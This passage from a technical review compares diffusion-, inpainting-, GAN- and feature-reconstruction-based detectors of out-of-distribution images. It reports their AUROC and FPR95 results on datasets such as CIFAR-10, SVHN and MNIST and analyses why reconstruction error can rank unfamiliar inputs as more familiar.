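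| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| CelebA, upside-down CelebA | 0.532 | 0.564 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.933 |
| CelebA, mirrored CelebA | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.503 |

DDPM-OOD had a higher AUROC than DoSE on 13 of the 15 pairs. Its largest advantage was on upside-down images, which have the same colours and textures as the ID images, so a detector has to identify them by how their parts are arranged. No method could detect mirrored faces, but an AUROC near 0.5 is hardly a fault here, because a mirrored face is still a plausible face.

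The autoencoders detected OOD images well when the ID images were plainer than the OOD images and badly in the opposite case, because simple textures are easier to reconstruct. DDPM-OOD performed well in both cases.

Graham and colleagues also used MedNIST, a collection of medical images in six classes, such as hand X-rays and head CT scans. They trained on one class at a time and treated the other five as OOD. AUROC was at least 0.993 at both 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels, while the plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.997. This is easier than finding disease, since hands and heads look very different. Graham and colleagues suggest that larger images stay recognisable at higher noise levels, so more of the 100 reconstructions carry useful information.

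### How much the extra noise levels contribute

The single-level detector used only squared error, while the 100-level detector also used LPIPS, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the extra noise levels. A further experiment by Graham and colleagues separates the two changes. Averaged over the 15 pairs, AUROC is 0.668 for one level with squared error, 0.717 for 100 levels with squared error, and 0.795 for 100 levels with squared error and LPIPS. LPIPS therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the extra levels do. Without it, DDPM-OOD would only match DoSE, which averages 0.718.

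The extra noise levels still helped on most pairs, and they made the detector less dependent on picking a good one. With a single level, moving from step 250 to step 500 raised AUROC from 0.378 to 0.510 when CIFAR-10 was ID and SVHN was OOD, but lowered it from 0.904 to 0.748 when the roles were reversed. Making the memory autoencoder deeper and enlarging its memory had similarly mixed effects, raising AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 on FashionMNIST against MNIST but lowering it from 0.986 to 0.893 on SVHN against CIFAR-10.

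Some dataset pairs, however, do better with a narrower range of noise levels than with an average over all of them. When Graham and colleagues left out every level above step 400, AUROC for upside-down house numbers rose from 0.582 to 0.636, but for faces against a CIFAR-10 model it fell from 0.685 to 0.505, about the same as guessing. None of the restricted ranges beat the full range on average, so an engineer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect has good reason to keep all the levels.

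### Masking part of the image and filling it in

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, remove part of the image instead of covering all of it with noise. Their detector is called LMD, for "Lift, Map, Detect". Masking lifts an image off the surface on which images of its kind lie, and the diffusion model then maps it towards the surface of the ID images. An ID image should therefore end up closer to where it started than an OOD image does.

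The model needs no special training to fill in a masked region. It starts from pure noise and denoises the whole image one step at a time. After each step, the detector replaces the visible parts with the original pixels, noised to the same level as the rest of the image. Each new step therefore uses the visible parts as context, and the model tends to fill the hidden parts with something that fits. At the end, the visible parts match the original exactly, so any difference lies in the hidden parts.

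The size of the mask plays the same role as the noise level. If the mask covers the whole image, the reconstruction does not depend on the input, and even a familiar image comes back as a different one. If it covers very little, the surrounding pixels determine the missing ones, so OOD images come back intact. Liu and colleagues divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hide alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. In a 32 × 32 image, each hidden square is 4 pixels wide and has visible neighbours on all sides, except at the edge of the image. The next attempt hides the other squares, so two attempts test every part of the image.

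Filling in is random, so a single attempt may restore an OOD image well or a familiar one badly. LMD makes ten attempts, measures LPIPS for each and takes the median as the score. With distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, for instance, the median is 0.05, but the one bad attempt raises the mean to 0.13. AUROC rose quickly as the first few attempts were added and levelled off at about ten.

The choice of mask mattered most on handwriting. The table shows Liu and colleagues' AUROC for three checkerboard masks and one mask of random squares. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

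| Mask | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | MNIST, KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 checkerboard | 0.594 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| 8 × 8 checkerboard | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| 16 × 16 checkerboard | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Random half of an 8 × 8 grid | 0.591 | 0.990 | 0.912 |

A single square mask over the centre did worse than chance on MNIST against KMNIST, presumably because it hides most of the character and the model can fill in a different one. But on larger images of faces, a centre mask slightly outperformed the 8 × 8 checkerboard, which scored 0.991 with a single attempt. Faces are regular enough that the model can fill a large hole convincingly, and it put face-like features into the middle of OOD photographs. The face test used only 100 images from each dataset.

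Over 12 pairs of datasets, LMD had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.833 for the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues and 0.651 for a plain autoencoder. LMD averaged 0.989 on the six pairs of greyscale datasets (MNIST, KMNIST and FashionMNIST), but only 0.824 on the six pairs of colour datasets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.992 on SVHN but only 0.607 on CIFAR-100. When Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) re-ran LMD in *DUO*, it reached only 0.821 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

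LMD was also weaker than a plain autoencoder when house numbers were ID and CIFAR-10 images were OOD, with an AUROC of 0.914 against 0.981. Choi, Lee and colleagues looked at the house numbers with the highest LMD scores and found that the mask had sometimes hidden the part that identified the digit, so the model filled in a plausible but different one. Any detector that removes information from familiar images can make this mistake, and DDPM-OOD makes it at its highest noise levels. Standardising reduces the effect, because large changes are normal for ID images at those levels.

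Liu and colleagues also tried noise instead of masking, starting every reconstruction from step 500 and keeping the ten attempts, the median and LPIPS. AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.976, close to the 0.992 they got with masking and the 0.979 that Graham and colleagues got with 100 noise levels. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it was 0.941 with noise and 0.992 with masking. They used step 500 because it generally gave good results, so this experiment doesn't show how an engineer could find a good level without OOD examples. It does suggest that one well-chosen noise level can give good results when combined with a perceptual distance.

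### Degrading and repairing with a GAN

A reconstruction detector can damage and repair its input without a diffusion model. *SR-OOD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) either shrinks the image, which removes fine detail, or blacks out a rectangle, then repairs the image with a GAN called pixel2style2pixel. This network encodes the image into the latent space of StyleGAN, a generator known for realistic faces, and decodes it. Unlike a diffusion model, it must be trained on the kind of damage it will repair. Its training loss is the squared error plus 0.8 times LPIPS, while the detection score is LPIPS alone.

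Sun and colleagues argue that training a network to repair damaged images discourages the "identical shortcut" of copying the input, because the input no longer contains the whole original image and the network has to use what it has learned about the ID images. They tested this by training the same kind of network on undamaged images, images with blacked-out rectangles and shrunken images. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID. LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes.

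| OOD images | No damage | Blacked-out rectangle | Shrunken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.946 |
| LSUN | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.960 |
| iSUN | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.842 |
| Textures | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.927 |

Shrinking the image improved detection on all four datasets, whereas the rectangle clearly helped only on SVHN. A rectangle leaves most of the image untouched, so the network can still copy most of it, but shrinking removes detail everywhere. This result fits the argument about copying, but leaves open whether the network has learned anything about meaning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "semantics" is not well defined.

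The benefit also depends on the data. When a model trained on upright faces was used to detect upside-down ones, shrinking lowered AUROC from 0.959 to 0.902. A small upside-down face still shows which way up it is, so the network may have been able to repair it reasonably well. With drawings of Pokémon characters as ID, all three versions scored above 0.98 on every OOD dataset, so there was little room for improvement.

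Tuning SR-OOD requires OOD inputs or a substitute for them, because Sun and colleagues choose how severely to shrink the image, or where to put the rectangle, by comparing AUROC on a validation set. For their own detector, Choi, Lee and colleagues used rotated ID images as the substitute and chose noise levels at which the detector caught them. This needs no outside data, but it assumes that settings that detect rotated images will also detect unfamiliar ones.

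### The cost of many reconstructions

SR-OOD repairs an image in a single pass, but a diffusion model has to run once for every denoising step. A reconstruction from step 10 takes 10 runs, so all 100 reconstructions would take 10 + 20 + … + 1,000 = 50,500 runs per image. Generating a new image takes only 1,000. Graham and colleagues use a faster sampler, PLMS, which covers the whole range in 100 larger steps and reduces the total to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs.

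They reduced it further by using fewer starting points:

| Reconstructions | Model runs per image | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | – |
| 25 | 1,225 | 0.006 |
| 13 | 637 | 0.015 |

With 13 reconstructions, the detector still beat DoSE on 13 of the 15 pairs. With only two, however, its AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST fell from 0.974 to 0.390. Graham and colleagues found that when compute is limited, it is better to concentrate on the lower noise levels, which need less of it and are more informative for small images. They warn that larger images may need the higher levels.

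LMD's ten reconstructions take 10,000 model runs per image. Javid et al. timed this at about three minutes on a data-centre processor. Graham et al. and Liu et al. both consider their detectors too slow for real-time use. A hospital might wait a few minutes to learn that a scan is unsuitable for its software, but a self-driving car can't wait that long. Running the reconstructions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

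Faster generators are a more promising solution. Choi, Lee and colleagues use a consistency model, which learns to turn a noised image into a clean one in a single step. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, their detector scored 0.761 with the consistency model and 0.763 with a diffusion model that took many steps. One-step images are often lower in quality, which made almost no difference to detection on these small photographs but could matter more at high resolution.

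### Pixel error still includes detail unrelated to meaning

All three groups compared squared error with LPIPS on the same difficult pair, with CIFAR-10 photographs as ID and house numbers as OOD:

| Detector | Squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD (Graham and colleagues) | 0.402 | 0.985 |
| LMD (Liu and colleagues) | 0.155 | 0.992 |
| SR-OOD (Sun and colleagues) | 0.269 | 0.946 |

With squared error, every detector did worse than chance on this pair, even though the models had to restore missing information. This is probably because damage removes fine detail first, and a model can't know exactly what that detail was. Suppose a photograph of a dog has grass in the background with a pixel variance of 0.04. If noise erases the grass and the model restores different but equally realistic grass, the two textures are unrelated and the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A smooth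 house-number plate has little fine detail to lose. If its background has a variance of 0.0025, the same calculation gives only 0.005, so the model could also get the digit wrong and still have a lower error than on the grass.

LPIPS largely solves this problem because it depends less on the position of each blade of grass, but it can fail in other cases. With CIFAR-10 as ID and faces as OOD, DDPM-OOD scored 0.505 with LPIPS and 0.703 with squared error. Graham and colleagues therefore use both. In SR-OOD, however, adding squared error lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.946 to 0.847.

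LPIPS can also miss a change of meaning when most of the image is background. Choi, Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on churches that turns a bridge into a church. Only a small part of the picture changes, so the distance can be smaller than for a real church whose surroundings come back slightly different. Their remedy is to estimate the background's share and subtract it. They first reconstruct the input x to get x′, which should be an ID image with a similar background. They then reconstruct both images at a second noise level and compute

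S(x) = d(x, reconstruction of x) − d(x′, reconstruction of x′)

where d is LPIPS, averaged over repeated draws of the noise. Suppose the bridge has a distance of 0.20 and its church-like version 0.14, while a real church with busy surroundings has 0.22 and its own reconstruction 0.21. The first distance alone ranks the church as more unusual. After subtraction, the bridge scores 0.06 and the church 0.01.

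With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, subtraction raised AUROC from 0.667 to 0.760, and summing over several pairs of noise levels raised it to 0.775, compared with 0.620 for LMD. With the datasets swapped, the full method reached only 0.577, against 0.573 for LMD. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a model trained on it may be able to produce something close to many CIFAR-10 objects. Reconstruction would then change the meaning of those images little, whatever distance is used to measure the change.

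## Reconstructing learned features instead of pixels

Scoring with LPIPS reduces the weight of texture and background, but the generative model must still reconstruct the whole image. A feature-reconstruction detector passes the input through an existing image network and reconstructs the network's internal activations, or features, instead of the pixels.

In 2019, Huang and colleagues used their model, which roughly reverses a convolutional classifier, to examine reconstruction errors at different depths. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the pixel errors of CIFAR-10 images, house numbers and faces overlapped. At the sixth layer, the mean error was 5.8 for CIFAR-10 test images, 8.0 for faces and 10.9 for house numbers. But the most useful layer differed between trained models, and the researchers saw no good way to choose it without out-of-distribution data.

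### Two conditions for trusting the error

Zhou sets two conditions under which reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an input is. The input's code must lie among the codes of ID data, and the decoder must be able to turn those codes back into ID data. He combines them in one formula:

P(x is ID) = F(error of x) × P(the code of x is an ID code)

F converts the error into a number between 0 and 1, the share of ID inputs with a larger error. Zhou estimates this share by fitting a Gaussian to the errors on held-out ID data. For the point (100, 100) in the earlier ReLU example, F is close to 1 but the other factor is close to 0, so their product is also close to 0. F can serve as a score, though it is not strictly the probability that an input is ID.

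To make a small latent space workable, Zhou reconstructs the features just before a classifier's final layer. These features leave out many of the details in the pixels.

### One decoder for each layer

Zhou also divides the reconstruction into smaller steps. Suppose an encoder turns a feature vector v into f₁, then f₂, and so on up to fₙ. If v is ID, all the later vectors are ID too, so the chain rule of probability gives

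P(v is ID) = P(fₙ is ID) × P(fₙ₋₁ is ID | fₙ is ID) × … × P(v is ID | f₁ is ID)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each conditional factor involves only one layer of the encoder, so Zhou estimates it from the error of a decoder that reverses only that layer, rather than one that has to recover everything the whole encoder has lost.

The encoder uses a linear layer to turn the features into one score per in-distribution class, then a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. One decoder rebuilds the features from the class scores, and another rebuilds the class scores from the probabilities. The softmax loses only a constant added to every score, so scores of (2, 1) and (12, 11) give the same probabilities.

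To keep the latent space compact, Zhou trains the encoder with an ordinary classification loss. This pushes the probability of each training image's own class towards 1 and the others towards 0, so ID codes gather near a few corners of the space. An input with an unusually low top probability probably has a code away from these corners. The final score is the product of a factor for this top probability and a factor for each decoder's error.

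This design needs class labels for the ID data, for both the classifier and the encoder. Zhou calls the method unsupervised because it needs no OOD examples, but it is supervised under the definition that Graham and colleagues use.

### Why plain distance fails on features

To offset the small errors of weak features, Zhou divides the error by the length of the original vector f, where f̃ is its reconstruction:

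d(f, f̃) = ‖f − f̃‖ / ‖f‖

He tested each change starting from latent space autoregression, an older detector that reconstructs pixels and limits the latent space with a density model. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, averaged over five sets of OOD images and separately for crops of LSUN scenes.

| Version | Average of five sets | LSUN crops |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain distance | 0.863 | 0.700 |
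| Features, plain distance | 0.574 | 0.075 |
| Features, normalised distance | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Classification loss replaces the density model | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| Separate decoder for each layer | 0.986 | 0.990 |

Switching from pixels to features made detection much worse until Zhou normalised the distance. This normalisation accounts for most of the final accuracy. The layerwise factorisation adds 0.014 to the average. It also made the detector less sensitive to how strongly training restricted the latent space, which matters because an engineer cannot tune that strength without OOD data.

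With a Wide-ResNet classifier and CIFAR-100 as ID, Zhou's detector had an FPR95 of 0.066 on resized TinyImageNet photographs, compared with 0.245 for an ensemble of five classifiers that treated some classes as OOD during training. With a DenseNet classifier, Zhou's detector often did worse than its competitors. On resized LSUN scenes with CIFAR-10 as ID, for example, its FPR95 was 0.146, compared with 0.008 for the ensemble.

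Zhou attributes the difference to confidence. His detector works best when the classifier is very confident about ID images, so he trained both classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This lowered the Wide-ResNet's classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about one percentage point and the DenseNet's from 77% to 72%. Zhou's claim that the method does not harm classification is true of training the detector, which leaves the classifier unchanged, but training the classifier in the recommended way does reduce its accuracy.

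His abstract also reports an FPR95 of 0.002 for CIFAR-100 against crops of TinyImageNet. That result comes from a version that omits a constant used to keep the product of factors from collapsing to zero. The reported AUROC for the same version is 0.913, which is incompatible with that FPR95, because a detector that accepts 95% of ID images and only 0.2% of OOD images must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.998 = 0.948. Numerical problems with scores close to zero may explain the discrepancy. With the constant, the FPR95 is 0.015 and the AUROC is 0.994, which are consistent.

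### Features from five depths

Yang, Cheng and colleagues remove the need for ID labels and replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model. Their encoder is EfficientNet-b4, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The encoder stays fixed while the diffusion model learns to restore the encoder's features.

Yang and colleagues take feature maps from five stages of the encoder. Early stages respond to simple patterns, and later ones to more complex content. Each map has many channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position. The researchers average each channel over all positions. If a channel has the values 0, 4, 0 and 0 at four positions, its average is 1, and it stays 1 if the 4 moves to another position. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the averages can therefore show that there is grass but not where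 each blade is.

Each stage now has a single vector. The method subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then joins the five vectors into one of 720 numbers. This normalisation gives every vector from the same stage the same Euclidean length, whatever the image. Weak features should therefore gain no advantage, which addresses the problem Zhou solved by normalising the distance.

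The diffusion model adds noise to this vector in up to 100 steps, just as an image model adds it to pixels. A network of 16 residual blocks learns to restore the clean vector. In each block, a shortcut carries the input past the layers, so the layers only need to compute a correction. The network predicts the clean vector rather than the noise, and its training loss is the squared error of that prediction.

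At test time, the detector works as follows:

1. Extract the 720 features and add noise up to a chosen step t.
2. Predict the clean features from the noisy ones.
3. Work out how much noise that prediction implies, and use it to construct a less noisy version of the features.
4. Repeat the prediction and construction until no noise remains, then compare the result with the original features.

### Three scores for the same reconstruction

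The simplest of the three scores is the mean squared error over all 720 numbers. Another measures how much this error fell during training:

LR = error after the first epoch − error after the last epoch

Yang and colleagues score an input by how much training reduces its squared reconstruction error. They call this likelihood regret (LR), after a score that Xiao and colleagues proposed for VAEs in 2020. Suppose training reduces the error on a familiar image from 1.0 to 0.1, but on an unfamiliar one only from 1.0 to 0.8. Their LR values are 0.9 and 0.2, so a large value means that the input is familiar, whereas an ordinary OOD score is higher for unfamiliar inputs. LR requires reconstructions from two saved versions of the network, so it is slower to compute than the error from one.

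The last score, MFsim, uses cosine similarity. For each of the M = 5 stages, it measures the angle between the original feature vector fₘ and its reconstruction f̃ₘ, then averages and reverses the sign:

MFsim = −(cos(f₁, f̃₁) + … + cos(f_M, f̃_M)) / M

Cosine similarity does not penalize a reconstruction that has the right direction but the wrong length. For example, (1.5, 2) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (3, 4), although the mean squared error is about 3.1. MFsim also gives each stage equal weight. The last stage supplies 448 of the 720 numbers, so it carries about 62% of the weight in the mean squared error but only 20% in MFsim.

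The choice of score makes a large difference. With CIFAR-100 as ID and six OOD datasets, average AUROC was 0.864 for squared error, 0.892 for LR and 0.972 for MFsim. Average FPR95 was 0.530, 0.517 and 0.148, respectively. MFsim was also less sensitive than LR to network size. Halving the layer widths reduced average AUROC by 0.008 for MFsim and 0.051 for LR.

### Diffusion against an autoencoder on the same features

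The diffusion network averaged 0.997 with MFsim, with CIFAR-10 as ID and seven OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues also ran two detectors that reconstruct pixels. A VAE averaged 0.906, and DDPM-OOD, the diffusion detector of Graham and colleagues, averaged 0.782. The feature detector processed 999 images per second, compared with 11 for DDPM-OOD, because it works with 720 numbers instead of an image.

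Those pixel detectors differ from the new one in several ways, so they cannot show what the diffusion model itself contributes. To isolate its effect, Yang and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a VAE on the same 720 features and scored both with MFsim:

| OOD images (CIFAR-10 as ID) | Autoencoder | VAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.989 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.815 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
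| MNIST digits | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.796 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| KMNIST characters | 0.905 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.815 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| NotMNIST letters | 0.816 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.812 | 0.968 | 0.998 |

The diffusion average is 0.998 here but 0.997 in the main results because the main results use more heavily rounded figures. The gap between the autoencoder and the diffusion network was much larger with CelebA faces as ID and four sets of scenes, plants, animals and textures as OOD. The autoencoder averaged 0.417, which is worse than chance, and the diffusion network averaged 0.9998.

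Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion model capturing the distribution of the data more effectively. A simpler explanation is that their autoencoder has no bottleneck. It is the same 16-block network without the noise-level input. Its inner layers are 1,440 numbers wide, twice the length of the feature vector, and its shortcuts carry information past them. If it trains on clean features, as an ordinary autoencoder does, nothing stops it from learning to copy them. The comparison therefore shows that noise helps a network that could otherwise copy its input, but not how diffusion compares with an autoencoder whose code is small enough to force a loss of information.

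The VAE's results support this reading, because it closes most of the gap. Its average AUROC is 0.030 below the diffusion network's, and most of that difference comes from the house numbers, where the diffusion network reaches 0.989 and the VAE 0.840. Five of the other six OOD datasets contain greyscale characters or clothing, which are easy to tell from colour photographs, so they do little to distinguish the two methods.

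The VAE that reconstructs pixels is a different baseline from the one in the table. Yang and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues' likelihood-regret paper for it and say they followed the original set-up and code, so the VAE's score is probably likelihood regret. If so, its average of 0.906 is weak evidence of how well a VAE's pixel reconstruction error detects OOD images.

### The best amount of noise

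Yang and colleagues varied the noise step t from 1 to 100 with CIFAR-10 as ID. At step 1, all three scores performed poorly because the noisy features were almost the same as the originals, so the network restored both ID and OOD features well. Accuracy was highest between about steps 3 and 10, then fell with more noise because too little of the original vector remained for the network to restore even ID features.

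The best noise levels are thus near the low end of the range, and the engineer still has to choose one. Yang and colleagues say that being able to reconstruct from many noise levels avoids the need to tune for each dataset, but their test procedure uses only one level. They also found the best range by measuring AUROC on six OOD datasets, which an engineer without OOD examples could not do. That range, 3 to 10, is wide enough to make a bad choice less likely, but they report it only for CIFAR-10.

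### What the pretrained encoder contributes

Yang and colleagues say that their features make the latent space compact enough to exclude OOD images while leaving enough power to reconstruct varied ID images. The detector behaves this way on the far-OOD tests, but part of the compactness comes from EfficientNet. It had already learned from ImageNet which visual differences matter for recognising objects, and its features omit much of the remaining detail. This gives the diffusion model an easier task than one that learns from ID pixels alone.

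The detector needs no ID labels and no OOD examples of its own, so it fits Graham and colleagues' definition of unsupervised, but it uses a large amount of labelled data from outside the ID set. LPIPS also relies on a pretrained network, but only to compare images after reconstruction, whereas here the pretrained network determines what the generative model learns to reconstruct.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the encoder's quality. They repeated the main tests with ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, taking 1,792 features from three stages. The table gives average AUROC over the same six OOD datasets.

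| ID data | Score | EfficientNet-b4 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 0.969 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 | MFsim | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error | 0.864 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 | MFsim | 0.972 | 0.959 |

The choice of encoder has little effect on the accuracy of MFsim but a large effect on that of squared error. For squared error, the better encoder for CIFAR-10 is the worse one for CIFAR-100. Some individual results are also much worse than the averages. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the FPR95 of squared error was 0.212 with EfficientNet and 0.948 with ResNet50. At the FPR95 threshold, the ResNet50 version would have missed nearly all the house numbers.

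Another test used 100 ImageNet classes as ID, so the encoder had probably been trained on labeled images of the ID classes. Squared error had an average AUROC of 0.955 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.916 for DICE, a detector that uses a classifier trained on the ID classes. But on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, squared error had an AUROC of only 0.866 and accepted 72% of the images at the FPR95 threshold. LR was near chance on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 0.514.

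### Near-OOD images

The average of 0.997 comes from far-OOD images. Results in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper include harder pairs:

| ID and OOD images | Squared error | LR | MFsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.705 | 0.729 | 0.646 |

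With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, squared error on features does far better than LMD, the inpainting detector, which scored 0.607. It also slightly exceeds the best of three classifier-based detectors that Yang and colleagues tested, which scored 0.871 using ID labels. This is good evidence for reconstructing features instead of pixels. But MFsim, the best score on far-OOD images, is the worst of the three feature-based scores whichever of the two datasets is ID. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its FPR95 is 0.537, so it misses more than half of the CIFAR-100 images.

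TinyImageNet is comparatively easy to detect, although it too contains small photographs of objects and animals. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so their images have similar sharpness and compression, whereas TinyImageNet comes from a different source. Early encoder stages can pick up such differences. If this is the cause, part of the detector's accuracy comes from differences in how the images were prepared rather than in what they show.

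The detector's mistakes also suggest that the features still carry superficial information. Yang and colleagues found that it missed some OOD images with colours similar to CIFAR-10's. Other missed images showed cars and ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector of new content arguably should accept them. The detector also wrongly flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy shadows and little recognisable content.

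### Other encoders and other scores

A detector that works on learned features cannot distinguish two images that its encoder maps to the same features, however good its generative model is. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) shows how much detection depends on the encoder. Bhuyan trained diffusion models on features from CLIP, which learns to match images with text, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and ResNet-50. The score is the likelihood of the features under the diffusion model, not a reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains the same kinds of objects with added blur, noise and other damage.

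| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| Diffusion, DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| Diffusion, ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| Diffusion, all three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

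DINOv2 is good at separating similar classes, but its features change little when an image is blurred or noisy, so the diffusion model barely detects corruption. With ResNet-50 features, the model detects corruption better but separates similar classes less well. Compact features therefore still involve a trade-off. Discarding irrelevant detail makes familiar images easier to model, but an engineer cannot know in advance which details will be irrelevant.

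Bhuyan combines the encoders by converting each likelihood into a rank among held-out ID images and using the most suspicious rank. An input can therefore be flagged because of one encoder even if its ranks from the other two are ordinary. This reduces the risk of relying on the wrong encoder but does not remove it. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the combination scored 0.806 on house numbers, while CLIP alone scored 0.903.

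Bhuyan also proposes a way to predict an encoder's strengths from ID data. He blurred ID images and added noise, then measured how far their likelihood fell under each of his six individual models. The size of the drop correctly ranked all six by their accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10. This result is encouraging but narrow, since the models use only three encoders and the benchmark contains corruptions similar to the ones he applied. He warns that the method may not predict sensitivity to other changes, such as weather.

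The nearest-neighbour rows come from a method that trains no generative model and measures how far an input's features are from those of the closest training images. It beat the diffusion model on the same encoder's features in seven of the nine comparisons, including all three with DINOv2. Good features can therefore produce high accuracy without a generative model. Bhuyan's diffusion models use likelihood, so these results do not prove that nearest neighbours would also beat reconstruction error.

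Yang and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour detector, which averaged 0.927 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and 0.624 with CIFAR-100. But it used features from SimCLR, a different way of training the encoder. Testing a nearest-neighbour detector on their own 720 features would show more directly how much of the accuracy comes from the diffusion network.

Independent evidence about Yang and colleagues' method is also limited. Bhuyan compares his detector with six other diffusion methods, but not with theirs. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* that comparisons between diffusion detectors can depend on the trained model, the noise levels and the computing budget. They list Yang and colleagues' method among those that lack a shared protocol to control for these differences.

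Rouzoumka and colleagues' own detector adds a little noise to an image, runs a fixed diffusion model once and records the activations at one or two places inside it, so it needs neither an external encoder nor a reconstruction. For each channel, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the image, then measures how far these values are from those of ID images. They found that a single location late in the network was already highly competitive, and adding an earlier one gave their best single-run detector. They conclude that much of the useful information is present in a few internal activations before the model finishes removing the noise.

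In DUO, Javid and colleagues keep the reconstruction error but add a measure of how sensitive the diffusion model's intermediate features are. They report that this measure remains informative when reconstruction error is misleading, and that combining the two raises average AUROC by about 0.06 over the strongest competing methods.

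## When unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed better than familiar ones

Several models trained on CIFAR-10 reconstruct images of house numbers more accurately than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the VAE that Yamaç and colleagues tested reconstructed blurred video frames better than sharp ones. Javid and colleagues prove that even a denoiser with the lowest possible error on ID data can have a smaller error on OOD inputs. In such cases, more data, a larger network or longer training would not correct the score.

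### Two parts of the error gap

The proof concerns a single denoising step. Write a for √ᾱₜ and b for √(1 − ᾱₜ), so that the noised input is

xₜ = a·x + b·ε

Many clean inputs could have produced the same xₜ. The ideal denoiser returns their average, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ. These probabilities depend on the dataset, so ID and OOD data have different ideal denoisers, D_ID and D_OOD. The detector has only D_ID, and D_OOD serves as a reference in the proof.

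The detector's error on an OOD input x splits into two parts:

x − D_ID = (x − D_OOD) + (D_OOD − D_ID)

After squaring and averaging, the two parts simply add up. The cross term vanishes because D_OOD is the mean of the clean OOD inputs that fit xₜ. Subtracting the detector's average error on ID inputs gives

Δ = (R_OOD − R_ID) + M

Δ is the detector's average squared error on OOD inputs minus its average on ID inputs, so the score is inverted when Δ is negative. R_ID is the error left after D_ID denoises ID data, and R_OOD is the error left after D_OOD denoises OOD data. M is the average of ‖D_ID − D_OOD‖² over noised OOD inputs.

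The difference R_OOD − R_ID measures how much harder the OOD data are to denoise than the ID data when each dataset has its best possible denoiser. It does not depend on familiarity, and it is negative when the OOD data are easier to denoise. M is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD data. It is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, but it can be too small to offset a negative difference. For example, if the best possible denoisers leave an error of 0.08 on detailed photographs and 0.01 on smooth number plates, and M is 0.03, the detector's error is 0.08 on the familiar photographs and 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 on the unfamiliar plates.

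M also has a form that connects it to the density of the data. If p is the density of the noised ID data, the ideal denoiser satisfies

D_ID(xₜ) = (xₜ + b²·∇log p(xₜ)) / a

where ∇log p is the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable inputs. M is therefore b⁴/a² times the average squared difference between the ID and OOD gradients. Both gradients have to agree wherever noised OOD inputs fall for M to be zero.

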